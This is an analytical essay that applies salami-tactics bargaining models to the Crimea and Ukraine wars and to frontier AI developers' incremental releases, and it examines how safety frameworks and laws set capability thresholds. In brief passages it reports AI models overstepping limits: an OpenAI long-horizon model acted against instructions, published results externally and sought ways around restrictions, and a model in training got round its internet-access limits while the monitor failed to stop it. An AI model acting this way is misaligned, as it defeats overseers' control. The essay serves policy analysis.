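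In February 2014 soldiers without insignia set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine and seized the parliament, airports and military bases. Putin called them local self-defence groups and admitted only afterwards that Russian servicemen had backed them. Ukraine's interim government, new and without American military support, told its forces not to resist. A referendum followed, and the official result was 97 per cent in favour of joining Russia on a turnout of 83 per cent. Putin's Human Rights Council accidentally published figures of 50 to 60 per cent in favour on a turnout of 30 per cent.

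Maass treats the United States as the rival in both episodes. This choice matters because Georgia fought and lost, while the United States stayed out of the fighting. Joining would have risked war with a nuclear power over places it considered peripheral. "We don't need a war," President Barack Obama said of Crimea.

Obama and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2014, so Maass explains the seizure of Crimea as a step Putin took expecting punishment. Seizing Crimea guaranteed Russia the naval base at Sevastopol and, together with the separatist war in eastern Ukraine, halted Ukraine's progress towards NATO. Putin's approval rating rose by about 20 points to over 80 per cent. Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Putin probably expected a lower cost because he acted before the oil price collapsed.

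The sanctions fit the game less well than the annexation does. In the game, the rival gains nothing from punishment itself and retaliates only for the chance of reversing the step. When that chance is close to zero, it should retaliate only if doing so would do it almost no harm or if it fears enormous further losses. The sanctions did lead to harm for Europe, since Russia responded by banning European farm products. Western governments may have wanted to deter the next annexation, or to show that they took the law against conquest seriously, even if they had no hope of getting Crimea back. The game counts deterring the next annexation as a benefit only if the current one is reversed, and it leaves out the second motive.

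Maass chose both cases because they fit the situation his model describes, so they illustrate the model rather than test it. He claims only "initial support" for it. In both cases, the expanding state kept what it took, at least up to the time he wrote. A test would need cases in which salami tactics failed, and others in which all five conditions held but nobody tried such tactics.

### A rival that sees every step coming

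In Maass's game, a rival resists the first step if it fears enough later losses. But foresight may not help, according to the model in Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Two states share a territory and know everything about each other. In each period, the first state announces a new division as a fait accompli, and the second accepts it or goes to war. War harms both and eliminates the loser. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each state held in the previous period, so a state that takes land is more likely to win a war in the next period.

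Salami tactics do not require deception. In Fearon's model, the second state knows that another demand will follow. It still accepts a small enough demand, because doing so gives it another period of peace with what it has left, and it can fight later from a slightly weaker position. The first state takes exactly enough to leave the second indifferent between fighting and accepting. In Maass's game, a rival that accepts has no later chance to fight, so it counts everything it fears losing as lost.

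How far the slicing goes depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. In the simplest version, a state with 60 per cent of the land has a 60 per cent chance of victory. Fearon shows that if the second state is neutral towards risk, each slice is then *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is now that state's cost of war and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. For example, if *c* is 1, the value of holding the entire territory for one period, and *δ* is 0.9, each slice is 1 per cent of the territory, and a state that begins with half of it has nothing left after 50 steps. If the state is more patient, with a *δ* of 0.95, the slices are a quarter of that size and it loses everything after 200 steps.

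The result is quite different when land has less effect on the odds of winning, for example because attackers find it hard to advance. If extra land improves the odds only half as much, and the other numbers stay at 1 and 0.9, the first state takes 1.8 per cent of the territory in its first step, less in each later one, and never gets beyond 70 per cent. At that point the second state holds 30 per cent of the land but would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. After subtracting its losses from fighting, it would do equally well from war or peace, so it will concede nothing more. If extra land improves the odds more than in the simplest version, the side that starts far enough ahead eliminates the other or comes close to it.

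This process stays peaceful only because the first state can always find a slice too small for the second to fight over. In Fearon's counterexample, gaining control of the far side of a river or mountain range brings a sudden jump in military advantage. The second state may prefer to fight before it loses that position, since the first cannot commit to not using its new strength. A dispute over something that can only be divided into large pieces can have the same effect. Powell (2006) gives the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich Crisis as an example of bargaining over something that affects later bargaining power. The Sudetenland contained the country's main border fortifications, and Germany occupied Prague less than six months after acquiring it. Maass also mentions an objection from the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, who showed that even Fearon's case without sudden jumps can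 end in war if the two states value the future differently.

### States that want only a little

States in Fearon's model always want more land, but Schultz and Goemans (2019) argue in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war* that most real states do not. (This is Henk Goemans of the University of Rochester, not the first author of *Position*.) More territory may bring a state little benefit or cost too much to absorb and govern, so governments usually make well-bounded claims. Older models generally implied that a small demand weakens a threat, presumably because few would believe a state would go to war for so little. In Schultz and Goemans' model, a state known to have limited aims can make a small demand credibly, and the resulting settlement can survive a change in the balance of power.

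They then measured the geographic extent of territorial disputes between 1947 and 2000. The size of a claim was only weakly related to the relative power of the two sides, and dramatic changes in power did not affect it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states enlarge their demands whenever they grow stronger. On this evidence, a defender who treats every small claim as the first of many would often fight over a claim that was never going to grow.

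Smaller claims were also more likely to win some concession. Defenders may have trusted limited claims to stay limited, but that trust would also help a state that planned to demand more later. A claim is a public statement and may not reveal what a state wants or will come to want. In 1819 the United States agreed by treaty to a clear limit on its claims, but the limit lasted only until Americans wanted Texas. The data suggest that unlimited ambition is unusual, but a defender can't use them to determine whether a particular neighbour will stop at its stated claim.

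### Steps that are hard to see

So far the rival has known what the state took, but often it doesn't. A rival may not know whether an airstrip on a disputed island is for civilian or military use, and a regulator may not know how much a factory will pollute. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a game in which one side, the claimant, takes a share of something, and the other side sees only an imperfect signal of the share's size before it accepts or fights.

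Some conflict is then unavoidable, even if both sides know each other's preferences. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more and more, until accepting made no sense. So the responder has to fight whenever the signal is bad enough, and sometimes it will fight over a claim it would have accepted if it had seen the claim clearly. This risk grows as the signal gets noisier.

When the game is repeated, the result depends on who sees the signal. If both sides see it and it is informative enough, the responder can draw a line and hold the claimant to a modest share. If the responder let a breach pass, both sides would know that deterrence had failed, and the prospect of lasting conflict after such a failure gives the responder a reason to act. The responder is tempted to ignore a breach if it alone sees the signal, because fighting would hurt it and the claimant cannot tell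 that a line was crossed. The claimant anticipates this and takes more. Wolitzky finds that deterrence then fails for a large class of strategies.

In another version of the model, a fight never ends once it begins. The chance that the two sides are in conflict then approaches certainty over time, so a state that keeps taking slices will eventually provoke the war it was trying to avoid.

### Ukraine since 2022

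Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, which included an attempt to take Kyiv, was far too large to count as a small step. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank assets, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment network and sent Ukraine weapons on a scale they had not considered in 2014. They did not send troops to fight, because war with a nuclear power would have been as dangerous as before, but these measures gave them less dangerous ways to resist.

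Ukraine had also changed. It had told its garrisons in Crimea not to resist, but in 2022 its army fought, and Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv within about six weeks. During eight years of war in the east, Ukraine had both reason and time to rebuild its forces, with Western training. Russia's earlier slices had secured Crimea but probably made the rest of Ukraine harder to take.

In terms of Maass's game, the immediate loss in 2022 was much larger than in 2014, the fear of further losses was greater after Georgia, Crimea and the war in the east, and the chance of resisting successfully had risen. Any of these changes could lead a state to retaliate rather than accept the loss. All three happened together, so comparing 2014 with 2022 can't show which mattered most. The comparison does fit his warning that a state's record of small gains can make retaliation against it more likely.

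Ukraine's Western supporters then used salami tactics themselves. The United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022 and promised Patriot air defence missiles that December. Western governments agreed to send modern battle tanks in January 2023 and F-16 fighters later that year. In November 2024 President Joe Biden allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. His administration had earlier refused several of these steps because it thought they were too likely to widen the war. Russia made nuclear threats, revised its nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of missile at the city of Dnipro, but by the end of 2024 it had not attacked a NATO country over the deliveries. Each time, it had to decide whether one more weapon was worth a war with the alliance.

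The deliveries have all four of Maass's features, though they lack the surprise of Crimea. Governments argued about most of them in public for months, and critics complained that Russia used the time to move its depots out of range and dig in. The slow pace may have reflected caution and disagreement among allies more than any plan to stay below Russia's threshold, though the two would have looked much alike from Moscow. Small steps kept the risk of escalation down, but they were less effective because they gave the other side time to prepare.

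### Stopping the first slice

Maass proposes a countermeasure for each of his five conditions. One is for defenders to make retaliation less damaging to themselves by preparing a wider range of responses, including sanctions, cyber operations and even faits accomplis of their own against unconnected interests elsewhere. In the invented example, with a 0.5 chance of reversal and no fear of later losses, if retaliating harms the rival by 1 instead of 3, the largest slice it will tolerate falls from 6 to 2.

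They should also keep a step from becoming irreversible. The rebels at Baton Rouge and the unmarked soldiers in Crimea succeeded because they surprised the local authorities. Better intelligence and fortified key points would give a defender more time to respond before an intruder consolidates control. Visible preparations also increase what an intruder stands to lose by taking the step, which is his third recommendation. He cites the battalions that NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states. He wants such forces to add to the local defence, which is more than the tripwire role that Altman often favours.

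Governments should also work out in advance where a series of small losses would threaten a core interest, and maintain enough agreement at home to act on that judgement. To discourage an adversary from expecting further gains, they should signal clearly, hold states responsible for what their proxies do, and rely on formal alliances more than on general principles. The legal ban on conquest, for example, did not stop Iraq from invading Kuwait or Russia from taking Crimea.

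Denial means making the step fail or become too burdensome at the outset. Maass prefers it to threats of military punishment afterwards, because it leaves the attacker to decide whether to escalate. But someone has to pay for denial beforehand, and salami tactics usually target places the defender considers peripheral, where it has the least reason to spend the money.

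## Whether AI developers' small steps are salami tactics

Frontier developers' releases resemble the slices in salami tactics, but they fit some of the four features of Maass's definition better than others. Whether they count as salami tactics also depends on whom the developer is supposed to be taking something from. The table compares two possible targets, a government that might regulate the developer and a competing developer.

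| Feature | Developer and regulator | Two competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry in which one side's gain is the other's loss | Weak: they dispute who decides, but share many aims | Partial: only one can lead, but both can grow |
| Fait accompli | Strong for open weights, weak for hosted models | In form only: the rival has no need to reverse it |
| Step kept small to avoid a response | Often small, but no public evidence of this purpose | No: a release spurs the rival to respond |
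| Prospect of another step | Strong | Strong |

### A developer and its regulator

Spain lost Florida when the United States gained it, but a government loses nothing comparable when a company builds a better model, and it may want the model for itself. President Trump has stressed that the United States must keep its lead over China, and he opposes regulation that he thinks could slow the industry, according to *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, an account of a Bloomberg report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. For a government with those aims, a new American model is partly its own gain. Governments and developers do compete over who decides when a model is safe enough to release, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 was partly such a contest. Even then, Anthropic said that the government should have a legal power to block unsafe releases, which a rival in Maass's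 sense would be unlikely to say.

If the regulator can also gain from a release, its silence is harder to interpret. Maass's rule can be adapted to show this. Suppose a release brings the public an expected harm *h* and a benefit *b*, and the regulator fears further harm *x* from later releases. Undoing the release costs *r* and succeeds with probability *v*. The regulator will then let the release stand when

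*r > v(h + x − b)*

For a hosted model, *v* is close to 1. If *h* is 2, *x* is 3 and *b* is 4, undoing the release saves 1, so the regulator will act if acting costs less than that. If *b* is 6 instead, the right-hand side is negative, and the regulator would leave the model alone even if withdrawing it cost nothing. This approval looks the same from outside as the reluctant acceptance on which salami tactics depend.

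Almost any release is literally a fait accompli, as a new smartphone is, because it changes the status quo and developers have mostly not needed anyone's consent. Unlike Russia's seizure of Crimea, which overrode a right Ukraine already held, a release overrides no such right when the regulator has no power of approval. Legality doesn't settle the question, though, because Maass's examples include longer patrol routes and new fortifications, which may also be lawful. A more useful test is whether the release leaves the regulator no option but a difficult reversal. Publishing a model's weights does that, while hosting the model on the developer's own servers mostly does not. Consent has also become less rare, as OpenAI's government-approved release of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

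A state using salami tactics tries to make each move look minor, while AI companies promote theirs. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. 24 Chasa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the growth of the most powerful models' capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Such warnings increase the fear of further steps, whereas a state following Maass's logic would try to calm it. A company might still alarm the public in general terms while reassuring regulators about each model, so its public statements don't rule out the strategy.

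Of the features of salami tactics, the prospect of another step fits AI development best. Developers use the revenue from one model to pay for the next, or use the model itself to help build its successor. But most successful manufacturers also reinvest in a better product, so a series of releases isn't salami tactics unless it has the other features too.

### Two developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are more direct rivals. They compete for customers, staff and the top of the rankings, and neither asks the other before releasing a model. But when one releases a model, the other has no reason to try to undo the release. It responds by releasing something better, which it was probably going to do anyway.

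A state uses salami tactics so that the other side will do nothing, but an AI developer's release gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A developer that wanted to beat its rivals would also prefer a large step to a small one, because a larger lead should last longer. Competition between developers is therefore better described as a race, in which companies take the small steps they can manage in the time they have.

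A release can still limit what a competitor feels able to do. If one company wins customers by shortening its safety testing, others will face pressure to shorten theirs, even though nobody planned this.

Companies can also copy each other's restraint, as OpenAI partly did after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its first four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but says that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. According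 to Head Topics' copy of the NPR story, OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What would show intent

Small steps are weak evidence of intent, because competition and ordinary engineering can also produce them. Internal documents would be much better evidence, such as a message in which a manager chooses the size, name or date of a release to avoid a review. Statistics could also help if a law required a review of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Many training runs just below the limit and few just above it would suggest avoidance, because runs planned without regard to the law should be spread fairly evenly on either side. The case would be stronger if legislators moved the limit and the cluster of runs moved with it. A large gap between a company's internal models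 and its public ones would be harder to interpret, because a cautious company might also release a strong system in stages.

No such document appears to be public, and nobody seems to have shown that a developer sized a step to fall just under a rule's threshold. Testing for this statistically would require data about training runs that companies mostly keep private. Some releases came without a full safety report, but haste could explain that as well as evasion could.

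Testimony from inside OpenAI suggests haste. David Robinson resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company, where he had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He also wrote that its employees are capable and try to make the right decisions, as 24 Chasa reports. In his job, he would probably have noticed if colleagues were trimming models to fit under thresholds, and he was willing to criticise the company in public. But he may not have attended the meetings that set release dates, and his account covers only one developer.

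The lack of documents is weak evidence, since few outsiders could find any. OpenAI's new assessors are unlikely to change this. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Zvi quotes their task as finding out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That task doesn't cover the developers' own intentions towards regulators. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' copy that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might well contain evidence about the timing of a release.

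### The case for small steps

Developers have publicly given a reason for taking small steps that does not involve evasion. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, safety would depend on treating present systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and OpenAI says it withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019 for this reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and so believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

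Small steps have advantages over large ones. Developers learn how people misuse a system while its abilities are still limited, and the public gets time to adjust. A company that kept its improvements secret for three years and then released them together would give up both advantages. Refusing small releases might therefore produce the large, sudden change that critics of small steps fear.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account of its past. According to The Decoder, he thinks the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release models in stages and still be much more cautious than OpenAI now thinks necessary, and the dispute is about how much evidence it should gather between stages.

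*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's best recent example of learning from a small deployment. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and never reached the public. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged the remaining cases to be minor. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own work, but the case is still fairly clear.

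A second defence is that a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, changed how people work and dealt with regulation, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. Electricity, similarly, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, and factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned them around production lines. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform society over decades. So institutions may have far more time to respond than the release dates suggest, even when the frontier advances every few weeks.

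Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 38 per cent of American employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as in the previous quarter. In another survey, 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. Altman called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" in February 2026. These figures predate most of 2026's models, and two flat quarters can't establish the pace of adoption over decades. But they show that a higher score on a capability index doesn't necessarily change ordinary workplaces immediately.

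### Three premises and their weak points

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi considers OpenAI's position well argued given its assumptions, but he strongly rejects several of them. Small steps are safe only if harms appear early, lessons carry over to the next system, and someone responds before that system arrives.

Harms that appear early are usually the frequent ones. If a model gives bad medical advice, its millions of users will soon reveal the problem. They may not reveal that a model could help a terrorist, because that harm might happen only once, without warning, and be enormous. Slow adoption gives little protection here because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They propose countering misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single barrier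 has to hold. Even in OpenAI's internal trial, the early warning came with a small loss of control. The model published some of its results outside the company against instructions. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it.

OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The long-running model is an example. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Judging by the earlier models, one would have thought the restrictions were stronger than they were.

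Robinson gives another example, which 24 Chasa summarises. After AI agents took unauthorised actions during a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed its safeguards. A model in training then got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically. The alarm had worked, but the earlier fixes had not prevented a related failure. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

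Whether a response comes in time depends on who has to make it, and a developer can delay its own next step. OpenAI says it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it now requires a safety review before a model enters each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It admits that these requirements slow its releases, so the pace is partly the developer's choice. Robinson thinks OpenAI has chosen badly and wants safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster. A spokesperson replied in Gulf News that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

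Governments and the public do not control the pace in the same way, and smaller steps do not help them catch up. If capability rises by *g* points a year and a response takes *L* years, the response will always be about *gL* points behind. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a six-month response would be seven points behind, even if developers made every step half as large and took steps twice as often. Smaller steps make each release less surprising and make it easier to trace a new fault to a particular change, but only slower growth or a faster response can reduce the gap.

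### What applies without a hostile plan

Maass's rule for accepting a step depends on what the responder expects, not on the motives of the side taking the step. In the earlier invented example, the rival accepted ten small losses because it thought each would be the last. A regulator that assesses every release separately makes the same mistake if the harms of successive releases add up, whether the developer is evading the rules, racing a competitor or trying to be careful.

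As in Fearon's model, each gain could also strengthen a developer's position in the next round, if businesses and public agencies came to depend on its AI models. Withdrawing a model would then disrupt more people's work after each release, so *r* would rise.

People may even accept these steps more readily than the loss of land. *Salami Tactics* notes that leaders tend to keep comparing their position after a loss with the one they had before, which makes them less willing to accept the loss. Users of a new model mostly experience a gain. Any loss, such as a higher risk of a serious accident, is spread across the public and may be invisible for years, so there is little of the resentment that sometimes makes a state fight for a small island.

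Some of Maass's remedies therefore still make sense. Governments can prepare milder responses than a complete shutdown, act before a release becomes irreversible and decide in advance how much total change would be too much. Kapoor and Narayanan would set a high bar for measures that restrict companies because of harms that have not yet happened, burden people who are not directly responsible or bypass the normal process of government. They object much less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

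Punishment meant to deter an aggressor is harder to justify without evidence of aggression. A developer that releases in small stages out of caution, and reports the faults it finds, might respond to punishment by reporting less or by saving its improvements for one large release.

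## Capability thresholds and the steps that fall below them

One of Maass's remedies for salami tactics is to decide in advance how much total change would be too much. Safety frameworks and AI laws attempt something similar with two kinds of limit. Capability thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. Triggers apply earlier and determine whether a new version differs enough from older ones to need the full tests. A small step can fall below the trigger and still carry a model over a threshold, and the developer won't find out if it doesn't run the tests.

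### Counting computation

The earliest frameworks measured steps mainly in effective compute, the computation that goes into training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Doubling both the computation and the efficiency counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, set the figure at twofold, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold.

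Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer between the point at which its tests gave warning and the threshold itself. The buffer was larger than the interval between tests, so a model should not have been able to go from a clean result to a dangerous capability before its next test. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

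Effective compute also did not capture improvements that needed little training. Anthropic therefore also retested after three months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work, an interval it later extended to six months. In the 2025 version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric for such improvements. This gap mattered more once reasoning models arrived in late 2024, since much of their advantage came from post-training and from computation at the time of use. All three companies have since dropped the multiples.

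### What counts as a large step now

The current triggers use descriptions instead of numbers. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models.

| Developer | What calls for a new assessment | Point of comparison | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
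| Anthropic | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it releases, major new agents (even internal ones), significant changes in how it deploys a model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Risks that an existing safeguards report already covers | None stated |
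| Google | First external release of a new frontier model, and later versions whose gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last version that had a full assessment | None stated for models |

Descriptive triggers can cover kinds of progress that a compute multiple would miss. OpenAI's rule, for example, applies when the company lets customers fine-tune an existing model or publishes its weights, although neither change makes the model more capable. But words such as "significantly" and "unexpectedly" leave the decision to the developer. Outsiders could have checked whether the old triggers applied if they knew the effective compute of two models, but developers seldom published those figures, so outsiders may have lost little in practice. Employees may have lost more, because they could have pointed to a number when arguing for a delay.

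Google's rule requires a full risk assessment of a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A large gain in translation, for instance, need not lead to a full assessment of biological risk. The company may use quick automated tests to decide, but someone still has to judge which skills are related to a given risk, and may judge wrongly.

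Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, regardless of what it has released in the meantime. They cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, the company gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the relevant kinds. Because the 30 days start with the company's own determination, the rule can't force the company to make one.

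### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶, ten times as many, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers chose computation, which is not a measure of danger, largely because a developer can estimate it before training ends, while capabilities become clear only afterwards.

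The European threshold applies to cumulative computation, and California's explicitly includes computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay below either threshold by dividing one training run into five. But a model can cross each threshold only once. After that, the threshold can't separate trivial updates from important ones, so another rule is needed to determine when the developer must reassess the model.

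In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The developer must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

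The European code of practice, which developers may sign to show they comply with the Act, is more detailed. According to the text METR reproduces, signatories run light tests at trigger points that they can define by time, training computation, stage of development, number of users, computation at the time of use or the tools available to the model. They assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and again if they have reason to think their grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. For their most capable models, they also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

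Another European rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If three companies in turn each added a fifth of the original computation, they would add 60 per cent in total, but no single company would exceed the one-third threshold.

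SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a trigger's legal force depends on which document contains it. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its practice. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from The Midas Project, which tracks such policies, Gallagher writes that Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies of this size.

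### How small changes add up

Suppose a rule requires a full assessment whenever a model gains 5 points on some index. A developer starts with a fully assessed model that scored 100, then releases six more, each scoring 2 points higher than the last. Whether the rule requires another full assessment depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison.

| Release | Score | Gain on previous release | Gain since last full assessment |
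|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 104 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 106 | 2 | 6, so assess |
| 4 | 108 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 110 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 112 | 2 | 6, so assess |

If the developer compares each model with the previous release, its models gain 12 points without an assessment. If it compares each model with the last fully assessed model, it carries out two assessments. Smaller steps would not avoid assessment under the second method, because the gains would still eventually add up to the 5 points that trigger one.

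Even with this way of counting, a developer can release a dangerous model without testing it. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 107. The model at 106 passes its assessment, and the developer then releases the models at 108 and 110 untested. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat a model as dangerous, or at least test its successors more often, once it came within 5 points of the threshold. Anthropic's old buffer followed this logic. Google now has "alert thresholds", set slightly below its capability thresholds, to flag models that might cross before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the capability threshold, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold.

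Google's rule measures gains from the last full assessment, so small gains accumulate as they should. Anthropic's rule for new public models is less clear. Under it, the company compares a model with all those whose risks it has analysed publicly, and the analysis can be in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. If a brief analysis in each system card is enough to reset the baseline, the company is in effect comparing each release with the one before it.

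The Risk Reports limit how far this can go because they are due on a schedule, even if a company splits a capability gain into small steps. At the recent rate of 14 points a year reported by Epoch AI, the frontier would move by 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. Other developers have combined scheduled evaluations with capability triggers. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or earlier if performance increased sixfold.

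OpenAI's framework avoids part of the problem because it applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses, regardless of how much the model has improved. A tiny improvement should therefore trigger an assessment if the previous model was already close to the threshold. But OpenAI needs to know how close the previous model was, and it learns this from the same tests that the rule is supposed to schedule.

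### Gains that leave the model unchanged

A new tool or a better scaffold can push a system past a threshold without further training. Goemans and colleagues examine what this means for model-level governance, their term for rules based on a model's capability profile. They describe three ways it can fail: developers may not discover what a model can do, they may discover it but be unable to make it safe, or the harm from an undiscovered capability may grow. They concentrate on undiscovered capabilities and argue that inference, systems and asset gains all make these more likely.

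Extra computation at the time of use narrows the gap between leading and lesser models. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts at a problem. An attacker may therefore not need to get past the safeguards of the best closed model. Access to the right data can matter as much, and Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have. Such an improvement might use a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold in the European one-third rule.

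Systems gains may also grow as base models improve. The paper predicts that simple aids, such as a basic search tool, will matter less to a highly competent model, but that complex systems of cooperating agents will matter more. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage, which Anthropic was unlikely to reproduce exactly in a test before release. The paper also lists three sources of gains that may become important later: putting models into robots, letting them keep learning after release, and the combined effects of many AI systems acting at once.

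Some of the paper's proposals would improve the testing of models:

- Instead of looking for the most a model could ever do, testers would estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get out of it in a given time.
- Developers would work with outside testers and national security agencies.
- After release, developers would watch agent leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, and test old models again when one appeared.
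- Forecasters would estimate how much better a model might perform once others had built around it.

Other proposals go beyond the model itself. Companies whose products greatly extend a model's abilities would test those products themselves, and could face extra duties in areas such as coding or cybersecurity. Rules for whole organisations could require a further review before a developer offers longer reasoning or a powerful new scaffold. Agents could carry identifiers and have limited access. Cloud providers might look for unusual patterns of computation or signs of misuse, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Society could also reduce the damage from anything these measures miss, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

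The paper answers two objections. The first is that the best demonstrations of systems gain, including Google's Big Sleep, relied on models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the base model is still the main constraint. The authors accept much of this, but reply that as the capabilities available to everyone improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most powerful systems still need a frontier model. The second objection critics may raise is that the alternatives are premature. The authors concede that several face serious obstacles, but would still rather prepare now than wait until model-level rules have visibly failed.

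Most of them work for Google DeepMind, and some of their proposals would move responsibility from model developers to cloud providers and other companies. Their technical argument may still be right, and they want developers' existing duties to continue. But monitoring every scaffold in the world is a much bigger job than testing one's own model properly, and a developer's known releases are a more obvious place to start.

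### Disputed releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get a separate one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later added that the model introduced no new way of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, which came out with a system card two days after GPT-4.1.

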